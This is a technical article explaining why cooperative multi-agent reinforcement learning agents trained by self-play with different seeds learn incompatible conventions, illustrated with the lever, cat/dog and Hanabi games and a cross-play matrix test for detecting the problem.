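# Cooperation that depends on the training seed: detecting over-fitted coordination in multi-agent reinforcement learning

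## Seeds, self-play and arbitrary agreements

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a job together. Chance plays a large part in the training, and it comes from a random number generator that starts from a single number, the training seed. Suppose an engineer runs the same training program twice, changing only the seed, and each run produces an excellent team. The engineer then forms a new team with one agent from each run, and it fails at a job that both agents do well with their original partners.

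In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on Yōkai, a cooperative card game, using 12 seeds and otherwise identical programs. Pairs from the same run averaged 7.5 points (their self-play score), while pairs with members from different runs averaged 1.6 (their cross-play score). The agents were the same in both cases, so the drop came from changing partners. Agents that learn together settle into habits that suit each other, and some of those habits are arbitrary and would have been different with another seed.

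### Agents, rewards and policies

At each step of a task, an agent receives an observation, which often shows only part of the situation, and picks an action. The task then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a numerical reward. In the cooperative case, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. The return is the sum of the rewards from one play-through, and learning means changing behaviour so that the average return rises. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far. A team's joint policy consists of the policies of all its agents.

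The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, mercifully shortened to Dec-POMDP. In the notation of Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, it is a tuple

(N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Oⁱ}, Ω, μ₀, R, γ)

Here N is the number of agents and S the set of states, while Aⁱ and Oⁱ are the actions and observations open to agent i. The probabilities of the starting states are μ₀. P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions. Ω determines what each agent observes, and R is the shared reward. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agent i's policy πⁱ turns that agent's own history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. The value of a joint policy π is its expected discounted return,

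J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The word "decentralized" refers to the histories. Each agent acts on what it has seen itself, and it cannot look up its partner's observations, or its partner's policy.

According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), every Dec-POMDP has at least one deterministic optimal joint policy, meaning one in which no agent chooses actions at random. So where a task offers several equally good options, a team can do as well as possible by always taking the same one. Which one may not matter, as long as the teammates agree.

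### What a seed controls

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went through a training program looking for everything that could make two runs differ. The program used deep Q-learning, a method in which a neural network learns to predict the return from each available action. Four of the sources were ordinary random draws:

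- the network's initial weights
- the exploratory actions that the agent tries during training
- the batches of past experience from which the network learns
- chance events in the environment itself

Seeds can fix the first four sources of variation, but not the fifth, the graphics processor, because many of its numerical operations do not repeat exactly by default. When Nagarajan and colleagues switched on a deterministic mode for those operations, repeated runs ended with identical weights. The same program still gave different learning curves on two different machines, so a seed identifies a run only for a given set of hardware and software.

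They then let one source vary at a time, training five networks for each on the Atari game Breakout, and found that a single source could change performance substantially. Reinforcement learning is unusually sensitive to such variation because an agent's own behaviour generates the experience it learns from. If two runs differ slightly early in training, they generate slightly different experience, which makes their behaviour diverge further.

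### Why agents train together

In the usual method, self-play, one training run controls all the players and adjusts their policies to raise the return they earn as a team. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, call it the predominant approach to learning in Dec-POMDPs. For two players it amounts to finding

π* = arg max J(π¹, π²)

with both policies free to change. The appeal is partly practical. Self-play needs no recordings of people and no stock of ready-made partners, and it can generate as much experience as the computing budget allows. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, ran some of their agents for 20 billion steps.

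Self-play also has well-known successes in chess, Go and poker, but those games are competitive. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two very small games to show why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, a program that plans for its opponent's best reply would score 3 points, and it scores 7 if the opponent plays carelessly. In the cooperative game, the program chooses a move that would earn 8 points if its partner also played well, but the partner makes the other choice and they get 1.

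A mistaken guess about the other player is therefore harmless, or even helpful, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but harmful in a cooperative game. Bard and colleagues add that in the first kind of game, a player can take its policy from any equilibrium (a combination of policies from which no player gains by departing alone) and lose nothing, whichever equilibrium the opponent is following. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, and players who take their policies from different equilibria may achieve nothing together, even if each equilibrium is an excellent solution.

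### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game with a single move. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they score nothing.

Two agents that train together soon solve this. Early in training they sometimes pull the same lever by chance, the reward reinforces that choice, and eventually both pull one lever every time, say the fourth from the left. Their return is then 1, the highest possible. There are nine such joint policies, one for each lever that pays 1, and the self-play objective scores them all equally.

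Suppose an agent from this run is paired with an agent from another. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine levers, the two agents match with probability 9 × (1/9) × (1/9) = 1/9, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would have earned 0.9 every time if both had pulled the odd lever. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 seeds, and the self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

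The odd lever is useful to strangers because there is only one of it, so each can pick it out from the description of the game and expect the other to do the same. Its exact payoff matters little, because guessing among the other nine levers earns 1/9 of a point on average, and an odd lever worth any more than that would be better. Agents that train together in self-play don't need it, since they can always get 1 point by settling on another lever. But an agent that pulls the odd lever scores zero if its partner learned in self-play to pull the fourth lever. The odd lever works only when both agents choose it, which other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, is meant to bring about.

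The game depends on the levers having no labels. Hu and colleagues contrast it with the "focal points" of game theory, which people find through shared background knowledge, such as the obvious place to look for a friend lost in New York. If the levers had numbers painted on them, two people might well both choose number one. Without labels, swapping any of the nine equal levers leaves the game unchanged. Such a relabelling is a symmetry of the task, and an agent that always pulls the fourth lever has a symmetry-breaking policy because it prefers one of several equivalent options. The pair's shared habit is a convention, meaning that it works only if both partners follow it and that another habit would have worked as well, as with driving on the left or the right.

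### Three larger games

Most of the evidence about seeds and partners comes from games with more room for skill.

**Hanabi** is a card game for two to five players, who try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Discarding recovers a token. A perfect game scores 25. A third misplayed card ends the game, which Bard and colleagues then score as zero, while Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points. There are never enough hints to identify every card, so good players have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning.

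**Overcooked**, in the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built from the video game, puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, and both receive a reward of 20. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way. Seeds can matter even in this setting. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents that differed only in seed on a layout where the cooks do best by passing onions across a counter. Pairs scored 163 when both cooks came from the same training run and 59 when they came from different runs.

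In **Yōkai**, players must gather cards that start face down into groups of one colour. The smaller version has nine cards in three colours. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then either turns up a hint card or places a hint card that is already face up. A hint may show several colours and may be false. Players may stop the game early for a much higher score, but they forfeit it if the groups are not complete. With two players and nine cards, a team that uses every hint correctly and never stops early gets 4 points out of a theoretical maximum of 20.

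The Yōkai scoring rewards understanding one's partner, since a player who stops early must trust what the partner's moves implied about cards the player has not seen. In Ruhdorfer and colleagues' experiment, pairs from the same run stopped early and won in 89% of games, while pairs from different runs did so in 18%. The agents had a memory aid that kept displaying the colours of cards they had already looked at. The game itself does not prevent strangers from playing well. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 points in cross-play on the same version, almost level with its self-play score of 7.5.

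### Uneven runs and incompatible runs

Reinforcement learning researchers have complained about seeds for years, but mostly about a different problem, that some runs learn better than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs with identical settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Splitting the runs into two groups of five gave average learning curves that differed by a statistically significant margin. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) shows that the problem persists. It covers agents trained on 59 simulated control tasks with 100 seeds each. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed with PPO, a widely used training method. The failed runs scored below the range given by the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation.

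All of those agents worked alone. In teams, every run can learn equally well and still produce agents that fail to coordinate with agents from other runs. In the lever game, a run that never learned and kept pulling levers at random would earn about 0.1, which would be obvious from the scores. A run that settled on the fourth lever and a run that settled on the seventh both earn exactly 1 in self-play, but agents from the two runs earn zero when paired. Averaging self-play scores over more seeds would estimate self-play performance more precisely, but it wouldn't measure how well agents from different runs work together.

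Bard and colleagues found both problems in Hanabi. They trained 50 independent two-player runs of one learning method with the same settings, and roughly a third got stuck below 15 points. Agents from runs with similar final scores had learned to use hints quite differently. One used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard its fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card the partner should play. If paired, these two agents would probably misread each other's hints.

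The researchers then took ten of the best runs and paired agents from different runs. Each agent had scored 20 or more with its own partner. In the mixed pairs, scores fell sharply, and some agents scored essentially zero with every new partner. Poor learning cannot explain the drop, because all ten runs were strong. Cooperation depends on the training seed when, as here, agents play well with their own partners but not with equally competent agents from other runs.

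Training runs with different seeds do not always produce different conventions. Bard and colleagues also trained agents with a method called Rainbow, and those runs had nearly the same strategies and scores. Most of the agents' hints named a rank, typically to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the agents' very short memory limited the possible strategies, and that early failures pushed all the runs toward much the same starting point.

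## How a random seed becomes a convention

In the lever game, separately trained agents settle on different levers. We can trace this process numerically in an even smaller game, where two players each choose action 1 or action 2 without seeing the other's choice. Each player earns +2 if the choices match and −2 if they don't.

### From a slight lean to a fixed habit

Let p be the probability that the first player chooses action 1, and q the same probability for the second player. They match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which makes their expected return

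J = 2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The return is positive when both players favour the same action, negative when they favour opposite actions, and zero when either player chooses both actions with equal probability.

A learning program usually adjusts these probabilities indirectly, through a number for each action called a logit. The softmax formula makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With two actions, only the difference between the logits matters, so we can fix the logit of action 2 at zero and call the logit of action 1 x for the first player and y for the second. Then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and q = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ).

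Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change each logit in proportion to its effect on the return. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, give the formula for several agents learning at once. In a game with one move, it comes down to the probability of an action times its advantage, meaning the amount by which the action beats the player's current average. Here action 1 earns the first player 2(2q − 1) and the average is J, so the advantage is 4(1 − p)(2q − 1). The two gradients are therefore

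∂J/∂x = 4p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

∂J/∂y = 4q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

Each player's direction of change depends only on which action the partner favours. The first player shifts towards action 1 if q is above one half and towards action 2 if q is below one half.

At p = q = 0.5 both gradients are zero, so a learner that followed them exactly would stay there. If p = 0.5 + u and q = 0.5 + v, with u and v small, then u changes at a rate of about v/2 and v at a rate of about u/2. The difference u − v shrinks toward zero while the sum u + v grows exponentially. Such a point is called a saddle because it is stable in one direction and unstable in another. Both players end up on action 1 if they start with p + q > 1, and on action 2 if they start with p + q < 1.

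Now take two training runs, one starting at p = q = 0.51 and the other at p = q = 0.49. With a step size of 1, the gradients give these values:

| Updates | Run A, chance of action 1 | Run B, chance of action 1 | Self-play return in either run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.157 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 1.80 |

Runs A and B have identical learning curves, but if an agent from run A plays with an agent from run B after 20 updates, their expected return is −1.80.

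By then the habit is also hard to undo. The factor p(1 − p) has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value, so agent A would change slowly even if it kept training with a partner that preferred action 2. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the limit of a fully deterministic policy, the gradient is zero even if the player could do better by switching.

The seed can supply the initial lean through the network's random starting weights. Even if both players start at exactly 0.5, it can supply the lean through sampling, because real programs estimate the gradient from sampled plays. Suppose the program makes a choice more likely after a reward of +2 and less likely after −2. A mismatch then moves the players by equal amounts in opposite directions, which keeps them on the dividing line. The first match moves both toward the action they matched on, which the random number generator determines.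 Later samples can reverse a small lead, but this becomes less likely as the lead grows.

Larger cooperative games also have stable equilibria and saddles. For learners that adjust their action probabilities directly rather than through logits, *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that an equilibrium is stable if any player who departs from it alone does strictly worse, and that an equilibrium in which every action keeps some probability is a saddle. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) extends the saddle result to equilibria in which only some of the choices are random, given a technical condition on the curvature. So where agents could stay undecided between several good agreements, a small change in their action probabilities is generally enough to start them moving towards one.

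### A safe action that self-play gives up

Some tasks have a third option that doesn't require agents to agree. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine two robots on a collision course that can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots that train together learn to swerve to one side, but the side is a matter of chance, so they crash half the time when they meet robots from other runs.

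Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, capture a choice of this kind in a payoff table. Each player picks one of three actions, and both receive the amount shown:

| | Partner: 1 | Partner: 2 | Partner: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player: 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player: 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player: 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

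The best self-play score is 2, which a pair can get by always choosing action 1 or always choosing action 2. In a large population of such pairs, half will settle on each action. Two agents from different runs then match half the time, for an average score of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. If every agent chose action 3, the average would be 1 in both self-play and cross-play. Unlike the payoff of the odd lever in the lever game, the payoff of action 3 doesn't depend on what the partner does.

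Early in training, action 3 looks attractive because its average reward is 1 against a partner who chooses evenly among the three actions, while each of the others averages 1/3. Once the partner chooses action 1 more than three times as often as action 2, action 1 has a higher average reward than action 3. From then on, each player's preference strengthens the other's, as in the two-action game. In Forkel and colleagues' training runs, the agents settled on one of the risky actions unless a strong entropy bonus kept their choices random, a remedy discussed later with the training methods.

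### What counts as a symmetry

The two risky actions are interchangeable, but the safe one cannot be swapped with either. Defining this precisely requires a test for whether a relabelling leaves a task unchanged. Hu and colleagues gave such a test for Dec-POMDPs, and Forkel and colleagues extended it to tasks in which the available actions depend on the state.

A symmetry φ consists of one-to-one relabellings, one for the states and one for each agent's actions and observations. If φ(s) is the new label of state s, and likewise for joint actions a and joint observations o, then the following must hold in every case:

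- μ₀(φ(s)) = μ₀(s)
- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)
- Ω(φ(o) | φ(s′), φ(a)) = Ω(o | s′, a)
- R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

The relabelling must not change any reward or the probabilities of starting states, later states and observations. In the games above, exchanging actions 1 and 2 for both players meets this condition, but exchanging them for only one player does not, because it turns every match into a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues use a broader definition that also lets the players swap places.

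A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If τⁱ is agent i's history of observations and actions, the relabelled policy φ(πⁱ) satisfies

φ(πⁱ)(φ(aⁱ) | φ(τⁱ)) = πⁱ(aⁱ | τⁱ)

The relabelled policy φ(π) does in the relabelled situation what the old policy π did in the old one. A joint policy is symmetry-equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ of the task, and symmetry-breaking otherwise. Always choosing action 1 is symmetry-breaking, because relabelling turns it into always choosing action 2.

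In the two-action game, the only symmetry-equivariant joint policy is p = q = 0.5, which earns zero and is the saddle point that learning moves away from. The three-action game has many such policies, because each player only has to give actions 1 and 2 equal probability. The best is for both players to always choose action 3.

### The cat/dog game

Agents can form arbitrary agreements about meanings as well as choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced a game in which Alice sees a pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob sits behind a barrier and cannot see it. Forkel and colleagues use the following version. Alice moves first and has four options:

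- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost
- leave the light off, at no cost
- remove the barrier so that Bob sees the pet, for a reward of −3
- bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1

If Alice has not bailed out, Bob then either guesses "cat" or "dog" or bails out for a reward of 1. A correct guess gives +10 and a wrong one gives −10. Alice and Bob share all rewards.

In a perfect code, the light is either on for a cat and off for a dog, or the reverse. Both codes earn 10 in self-play. If Alice comes from a run with one code and Bob from a run with the other, he guesses wrong every time and they get −10. They could have earned 7 by removing the barrier, since Bob would then guess correctly under any code.

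The learning problem closely resembles the two-action game. Suppose Alice uses only the light and Bob always guesses. Let a and b be the chances that she turns it on for a cat and for a dog, and let c and d be the chances that he guesses "cat" when it is on and when it is off. Their expected return works out as

J = 10(a − b)(c − d)

The first bracket measures how much the light depends on the pet, and the second how much Bob's guess depends on the light. Bob gains nothing by attending to the light if it carries no information, and Alice gains nothing by making it informative if Bob ignores it. Once both lean slightly toward the same code, each one's lean gives the other a reason to lean further. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a minimal version of the game, with two states, two messages and two actions, which also has exactly two perfect codes. It models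 learning by giving the sender an urn for each state, filled with balls for the possible messages, and making successful messages more likely in future draws.

In the cat/dog game, swapping cat and dog in everything the players see and guess, while leaving the light unchanged, is a symmetry that turns one code into the other. A symmetry-equivariant Alice must therefore turn the light on equally often for both pets, which makes it useless as a signal. Such a pair does best by removing the barrier.

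*Off-Belief Learning* tested self-play on its original version of the game, in which removing the barrier carries a penalty of 5 and Bob gets only 0.5 for bailing out. After ten independent runs, the researchers paired every Alice with every Bob. About half of the pairings scored +10 and the rest −10 in a checkerboard pattern, which shows that the two codes were roughly equally common.

### More to agree about

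Without the barrier, Alice and Bob would not have needed a code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "convention games" for games like theirs, in which one player has information that another needs and must signal it. With n equally likely pets and n signals, there are n! perfect codes: 2 for two pets, 6 for three and 120 for five. If every code is equally likely, two runs with five pets will choose the same one less than 1% of the time. Hanabi has five colours, and the game is the same under all 120 ways of relabelling them, so a convention that gives each colour its own meaning has 120 equally good versions.

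Hanabi players also have to agree on any extra meaning they read into hints. If two players' convention is to hint a card's colour only when it is ready to play, a hint that a card is green also means "play this". *Off-Belief Learning* adds that players can build on such a convention, for example by treating a refusal to play the hinted card as another signal. Some extra meanings are easy to guess, and Bard and colleagues note that even human beginners start pointing out playable cards. Others are not easy to guess, such as the colour hints that marked a partner's fourth card for discarding in one of their runs.

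Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure how much Hanabi play relies on meaning beyond the literal hints. For each card played, they calculate the exact chance that it would fail, given the literal hints and the visible cards, then compare the average prediction with how often the cards really failed. Agents trained to read hints only literally failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted. For agents from the same family trained to read the most into hints, the difference was 21.7 points. A partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards would also produce such a difference, so it doesn't prove that the meanings were arbitrary.

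When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the second group from making one kind of convention-based play, the agents lost few points, partly because the same plays turned up in other situations. Blocking several kinds at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77. Agents can evidently convey meaning in several ways, and chance determines which of them a self-play run comes to use.

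Larger teams make agreement harder still. Forkel and colleagues trained teams for Hanabi using PPO with a weak entropy bonus, then formed mixed teams in which every member came from a different run:

| Players | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

These averages come from only four or five seeds each, but the collapse is too large to be in doubt. Part of the reason may be that the chance of all members of a mixed team sharing a convention falls as the team grows. With two equally likely conventions, that chance would be 1/2 in a team of two, 1/4 in a team of three and 1/16 in a team of five. A single player who misreads the hints can also use up the whole team's allowance of mistakes.

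### The effect of memory

Forkel and colleagues also compared two kinds of neural network in two-player Hanabi. Feedforward networks respond only to the current observation, while recurrent networks carry information forward from earlier turns. The researchers trained 40 pairs of agents of each kind, using four seeds at each of ten strengths of the entropy bonus. The feedforward agents needed a much stronger bonus than the recurrent agents to play well with partners from different seeds.

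Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents without memory struggle to interpret a partner's signals. They can use only the latest observation, and conveying a message in a single observation takes a very specialised code. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the feedforward agents also used separate networks for choosing actions and predicting returns, while the recurrent agents used mostly the same network for both.

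Bard and colleagues' Rainbow agents seem to be a counterexample, since they agreed across seeds despite very short memories. The effect of limited memory on cross-play probably depends on which conventions it leaves possible. Agents from different seeds will agree if training steers every run towards the same simple convention, but they probably won't if many intricate codes remain possible.

### Why self-play does not correct this

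Self-play rewards an agent only for how well it does with partners from the same run, so the reward doesn't measure how it would do with anyone else. Relabelling a joint policy by a symmetry leaves its return unchanged, J(φ(π)) = J(π), so the two cat/dog codes earn exactly the same return. Forkel and colleagues' proof also shows that relabelling a policy relabels its gradient in the same way. If two runs follow the exact gradient and one starts from a relabelled version of the other's policy, its policy will remain the relabelled version throughout training, and so will the convention it reaches. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) states that learning cannot distinguish a policy from its relabelled version unless something like the initial weights or an added reward favours one of them.

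Where a safe option exists, the self-play objective ranks it below the risky agreement. Alice and Bob score three points less by removing the barrier than by using a perfect code, and the objective doesn't count the 17 points that removing it would save with a partner who had learned the opposite code.

An experiment by Forkel and colleagues shows that agents with nearly equal self-play scores can differ widely in cross-play. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and if the critic's errors happen to favour one of two equivalent options, they can push the agents towards it. The researchers varied how heavily training relied on the critic in two-player Hanabi. At one setting the agents scored 24.47 in self-play and 24.48 in cross-play. With heavier reliance on the critic, self-play barely changed, at 24.43, but cross-play fell to 7.94. That last figure is very uncertain,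 with a standard error of 9.6 points from four seeds. The gap also didn't grow steadily with reliance on the critic, since the heaviest reliance lowered self-play to 22.45 and left a gap of only about two points.

Arbitrary agreements can form without a symmetry. If matching on action 2 in the two-action game pays 1.9 instead of 2, the actions are no longer interchangeable, and action 1 is the better agreement. But action 2 is still the better reply to any partner who chooses action 1 less than about 49.4% of the time, so the run that starts at p = q = 0.49 still settles on action 2. Neither player can then improve by switching alone. Hu and colleagues found a similarly arbitrary convention in Hanabi agents that they had trained to treat all colours alike, which rules out giving each colour its own meaning. One of these agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth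 card. Relabelling the colours doesn't change that convention, but a partner from another run would have no particular reason to expect it.

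## Pairing agents from different runs

In the cat/dog game, two runs with opposite codes each score 10, and the conflict appears only when Alice from one run plays with Bob from the other. Swapping partners between runs also works as a general test. It requires only several runs of the same training program, with no human players or knowledge of the agents' conventions.

### The test step by step

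For a task with two players, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train S runs of the same program (S is now a number of runs rather than the set of states). Keep the code, networks, settings and length of training the same, and change only the seed.
2. Save both agents from every run and switch off learning, so that they cannot adapt to a new partner during the test.
3. Put the agent from run i in the first role and the agent from run j in the second. Let them play many episodes and record their average return, Mᵢⱼ.
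4. Do this for every combination of i and j, including those where i = j.
5. Compare the average of the S diagonal entries, where i = j, with the average of the S(S − 1) other entries.

The entries form the cross-play matrix. If πᵢ¹ is the policy that run i learned for the first role, and πⱼ² the policy that run j learned for the second, then

Mᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²)

self-play score = 1/S × (sum of Mᵢᵢ over all i)

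cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) × (sum of Mᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j)

cross-play gap = self-play score − cross-play score

The matrix needs both Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ because they can measure different pairings. In the cat/dog game, M₁₂ pairs Alice from run 1 with Bob from run 2, while M₂₁ pairs Alice from run 2 with Bob from run 1. Even if one network plays both roles, the roles may differ, as in Hanabi, where one player moves first. Forkel and colleagues therefore define the cross-play return of two joint policies as the average over both orders, ½(Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ).

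Filling in the matrix takes very little time compared with training. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 40 hours to train one two-player Hanabi run, but their code plays 5,000 games in about a quarter of a second. At that speed, playing 5,000 games for each of the 100 pairings of ten runs would take less than half a minute, after more than 400 hours of training.

### Two conventions in four runs

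Here is an invented matrix for four runs of a game with a top score of 25:

| | Second player: run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: run 1** | 20 | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| **Run 2** | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| **Run 3** | 3 | 4 | 20 | 19 |
| **Run 4** | 2 | 5 | 18 | 19 |

The self-play score is 20 and the cross-play score is 8.5, a gap of 11.5. The cross-play score averages two very different kinds of pairing, and no pair of agents from different runs scored close to 8.5. Agents from runs 1 and 2 play well together, as do agents from runs 3 and 4, and those four pairings average 18.5. The eight pairings that cross from one group to the other average 3.5.

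In the matrix above, each agent does nearly as well with agents from one of the three other runs as with its own partner, and fails with agents from the other two. The gap would have been the same if all twelve mixed pairings had scored 8.5, but then every agent would have had trouble with agents from all three other runs. The pattern in the matrix suggests two conventions, and an investigator could start by comparing how agents from runs 1 and 3 behave.

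The groups are easy to see because compatible runs are next to each other in the table. Swapping runs 2 and 3 would rearrange the scores into a checkerboard like the one from the cat/dog experiment. With many runs in arbitrary order, the groups may not be visible until someone sorts the runs.

The average also depends on how many runs settle on each convention. If the two conventions are equally likely, four runs have a one-in-eight chance of all settling on the same one. The gap would then be only about 1.5 points, and the test would miss the problem.

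### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced this test in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* under the name "joint policy correlation". They wanted to measure how much independent learners, agents that each treat the other players as part of the environment, over-fit to the players they trained with.

The experiments took place in small grid worlds. An agent could see 17 squares ahead, ten to either side and two behind. The researchers ran the same training several times with different seeds, then let every first player meet every second player for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Each entry in their matrix was the average of the two players' rewards added together. They used three games:

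- In laser tag, players fire beams of light. A player hit twice goes back to a starting point, and the shooter gets 1 point.
- In Gathering, players collect apples, which grow back at a fixed rate and are worth 1 point each.
- In Pathfind, both players get 1 point when both have reached their destinations.

To compare games with different scoring, Lanctot and colleagues calculated a proportional loss,

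(D − O)/D

where D is the average of the diagonal and O the average of the off-diagonal entries. A loss of 0.25 would mean that agents earn a quarter less with partners from other runs. The independent learners produced these results:

| Game | Same run (D) | Different runs (O) | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
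| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The paper gives 62.5% for the middle map, although its two averages work out to 60.7%.)

Laser tag is not purely cooperative, since each player earns its own points. Two players from different runs made fewer successful tags between them than two players from the same run, and this loss grew with the size of the map. Lanctot and colleagues connect this growth with visibility, because players see a smaller share of a larger map. A player that cannot see the other has to act on what it expects the other to do, which it presumably learned from the one opponent it trained with. The researchers noticed similar effects with deep Q-learning, so the problem was not limited to their main learning method.

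Gathering and Pathfind show almost no loss. Lanctot and colleagues presume this is because neither game requires coordination. In Gathering, an agent that is good at finding apples can find them regardless of who else is on the map. In Pathfind, the players share a reward, but each can walk to its own destination.

If the return is a sum Mᵢⱼ = fᵢ + gⱼ, where fᵢ depends only on the first player and gⱼ only on the second, then the diagonal and off-diagonal averages both equal the mean of f plus the mean of g. The cross-play gap is therefore zero, however much the runs differ in skill. A gap can arise only if the value of one agent's behaviour depends on what the other does.

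That dependence can come from uneven skill rather than a convention. In Pathfind, the pair has to wait for whichever player arrives later. If two agents from a fast run score 10 together and two from a slow run score 6, self-play averages 8, but both mixed pairs score 6 because the slow agent holds up the fast one. The gap of 2 comes entirely from the difference in speed. A loss as small as 2.2% could come from such a difference, or from chance.

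The proportional loss has a weakness too, because it changes when a constant is added to every score. In the two-action game from the previous section, agents get 2 with their own partners and an average of 0 with strangers, for a loss of 100%. Adding 2 points to every outcome leaves the game essentially unchanged but halves the loss to 50%. The plain gap stays at 2 in both cases, though it would double if every reward doubled. Reporting D and O themselves is safest, because readers can calculate either measure from them. Readers can also use the two averages to spot runs that never learned the task, which might show no gap because they score close to nothing with everyone.

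### Teams of more than two

With n players and S runs, there are Sⁿ ways of filling the places in the team. In S of them, every member comes from the same run. Lanctot and colleagues average over all the remaining Sⁿ − S teams. Forkel and colleagues count only teams whose members all come from different runs:

cross-play score = (S − n)!/S! × (sum of J over all such teams)

The fraction is one divided by the number of such teams. This version needs at least as many runs as players.

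The choice of rule can change the score considerably. Five runs of a four-player game give 625 possible teams, of which 620 are mixed under Lanctot and colleagues' rule but only 120 under Forkel and colleagues' rule. In 80 of the 620, three of the four players trained together. Suppose that each run settles on one of two equally likely conventions, and that a team succeeds only if all its members share one. The expected success rate is then 12.5% for teams whose players all come from different runs, but about 28% for the 620 teams. The broader average includes cases where a newcomer joins an established group, which may be closer to how people would use the agents. But scores from studies that use different rules are not comparable.

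The number of combinations grows quickly, so Lanctot and colleagues suggest playing only a random sample when there are many players. They also recommend a separate loss for each player in games where the roles or rewards differ, because a single figure could hide a much larger loss in one role than in another.

### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues introduced the term "cross-play" in 2020 and proposed it as an easy first check on whether a training method might produce good partners for people. Agents that fail to coordinate with agents from other runs of their own method are unlikely to do better with agents from a different method, let alone with humans.

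Twelve agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi, averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, with 10,000 games for each pairing. In one mixed pair, an agent used a hint of a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

The twelve agents, however, differed in architecture as well as seed. Hu and colleagues deliberately used four network architectures with three seeds each, so only 24 of the 132 mixed pairings match two agents with the same architecture. The score of 2.52 therefore mostly reflects pairs that differ in both.

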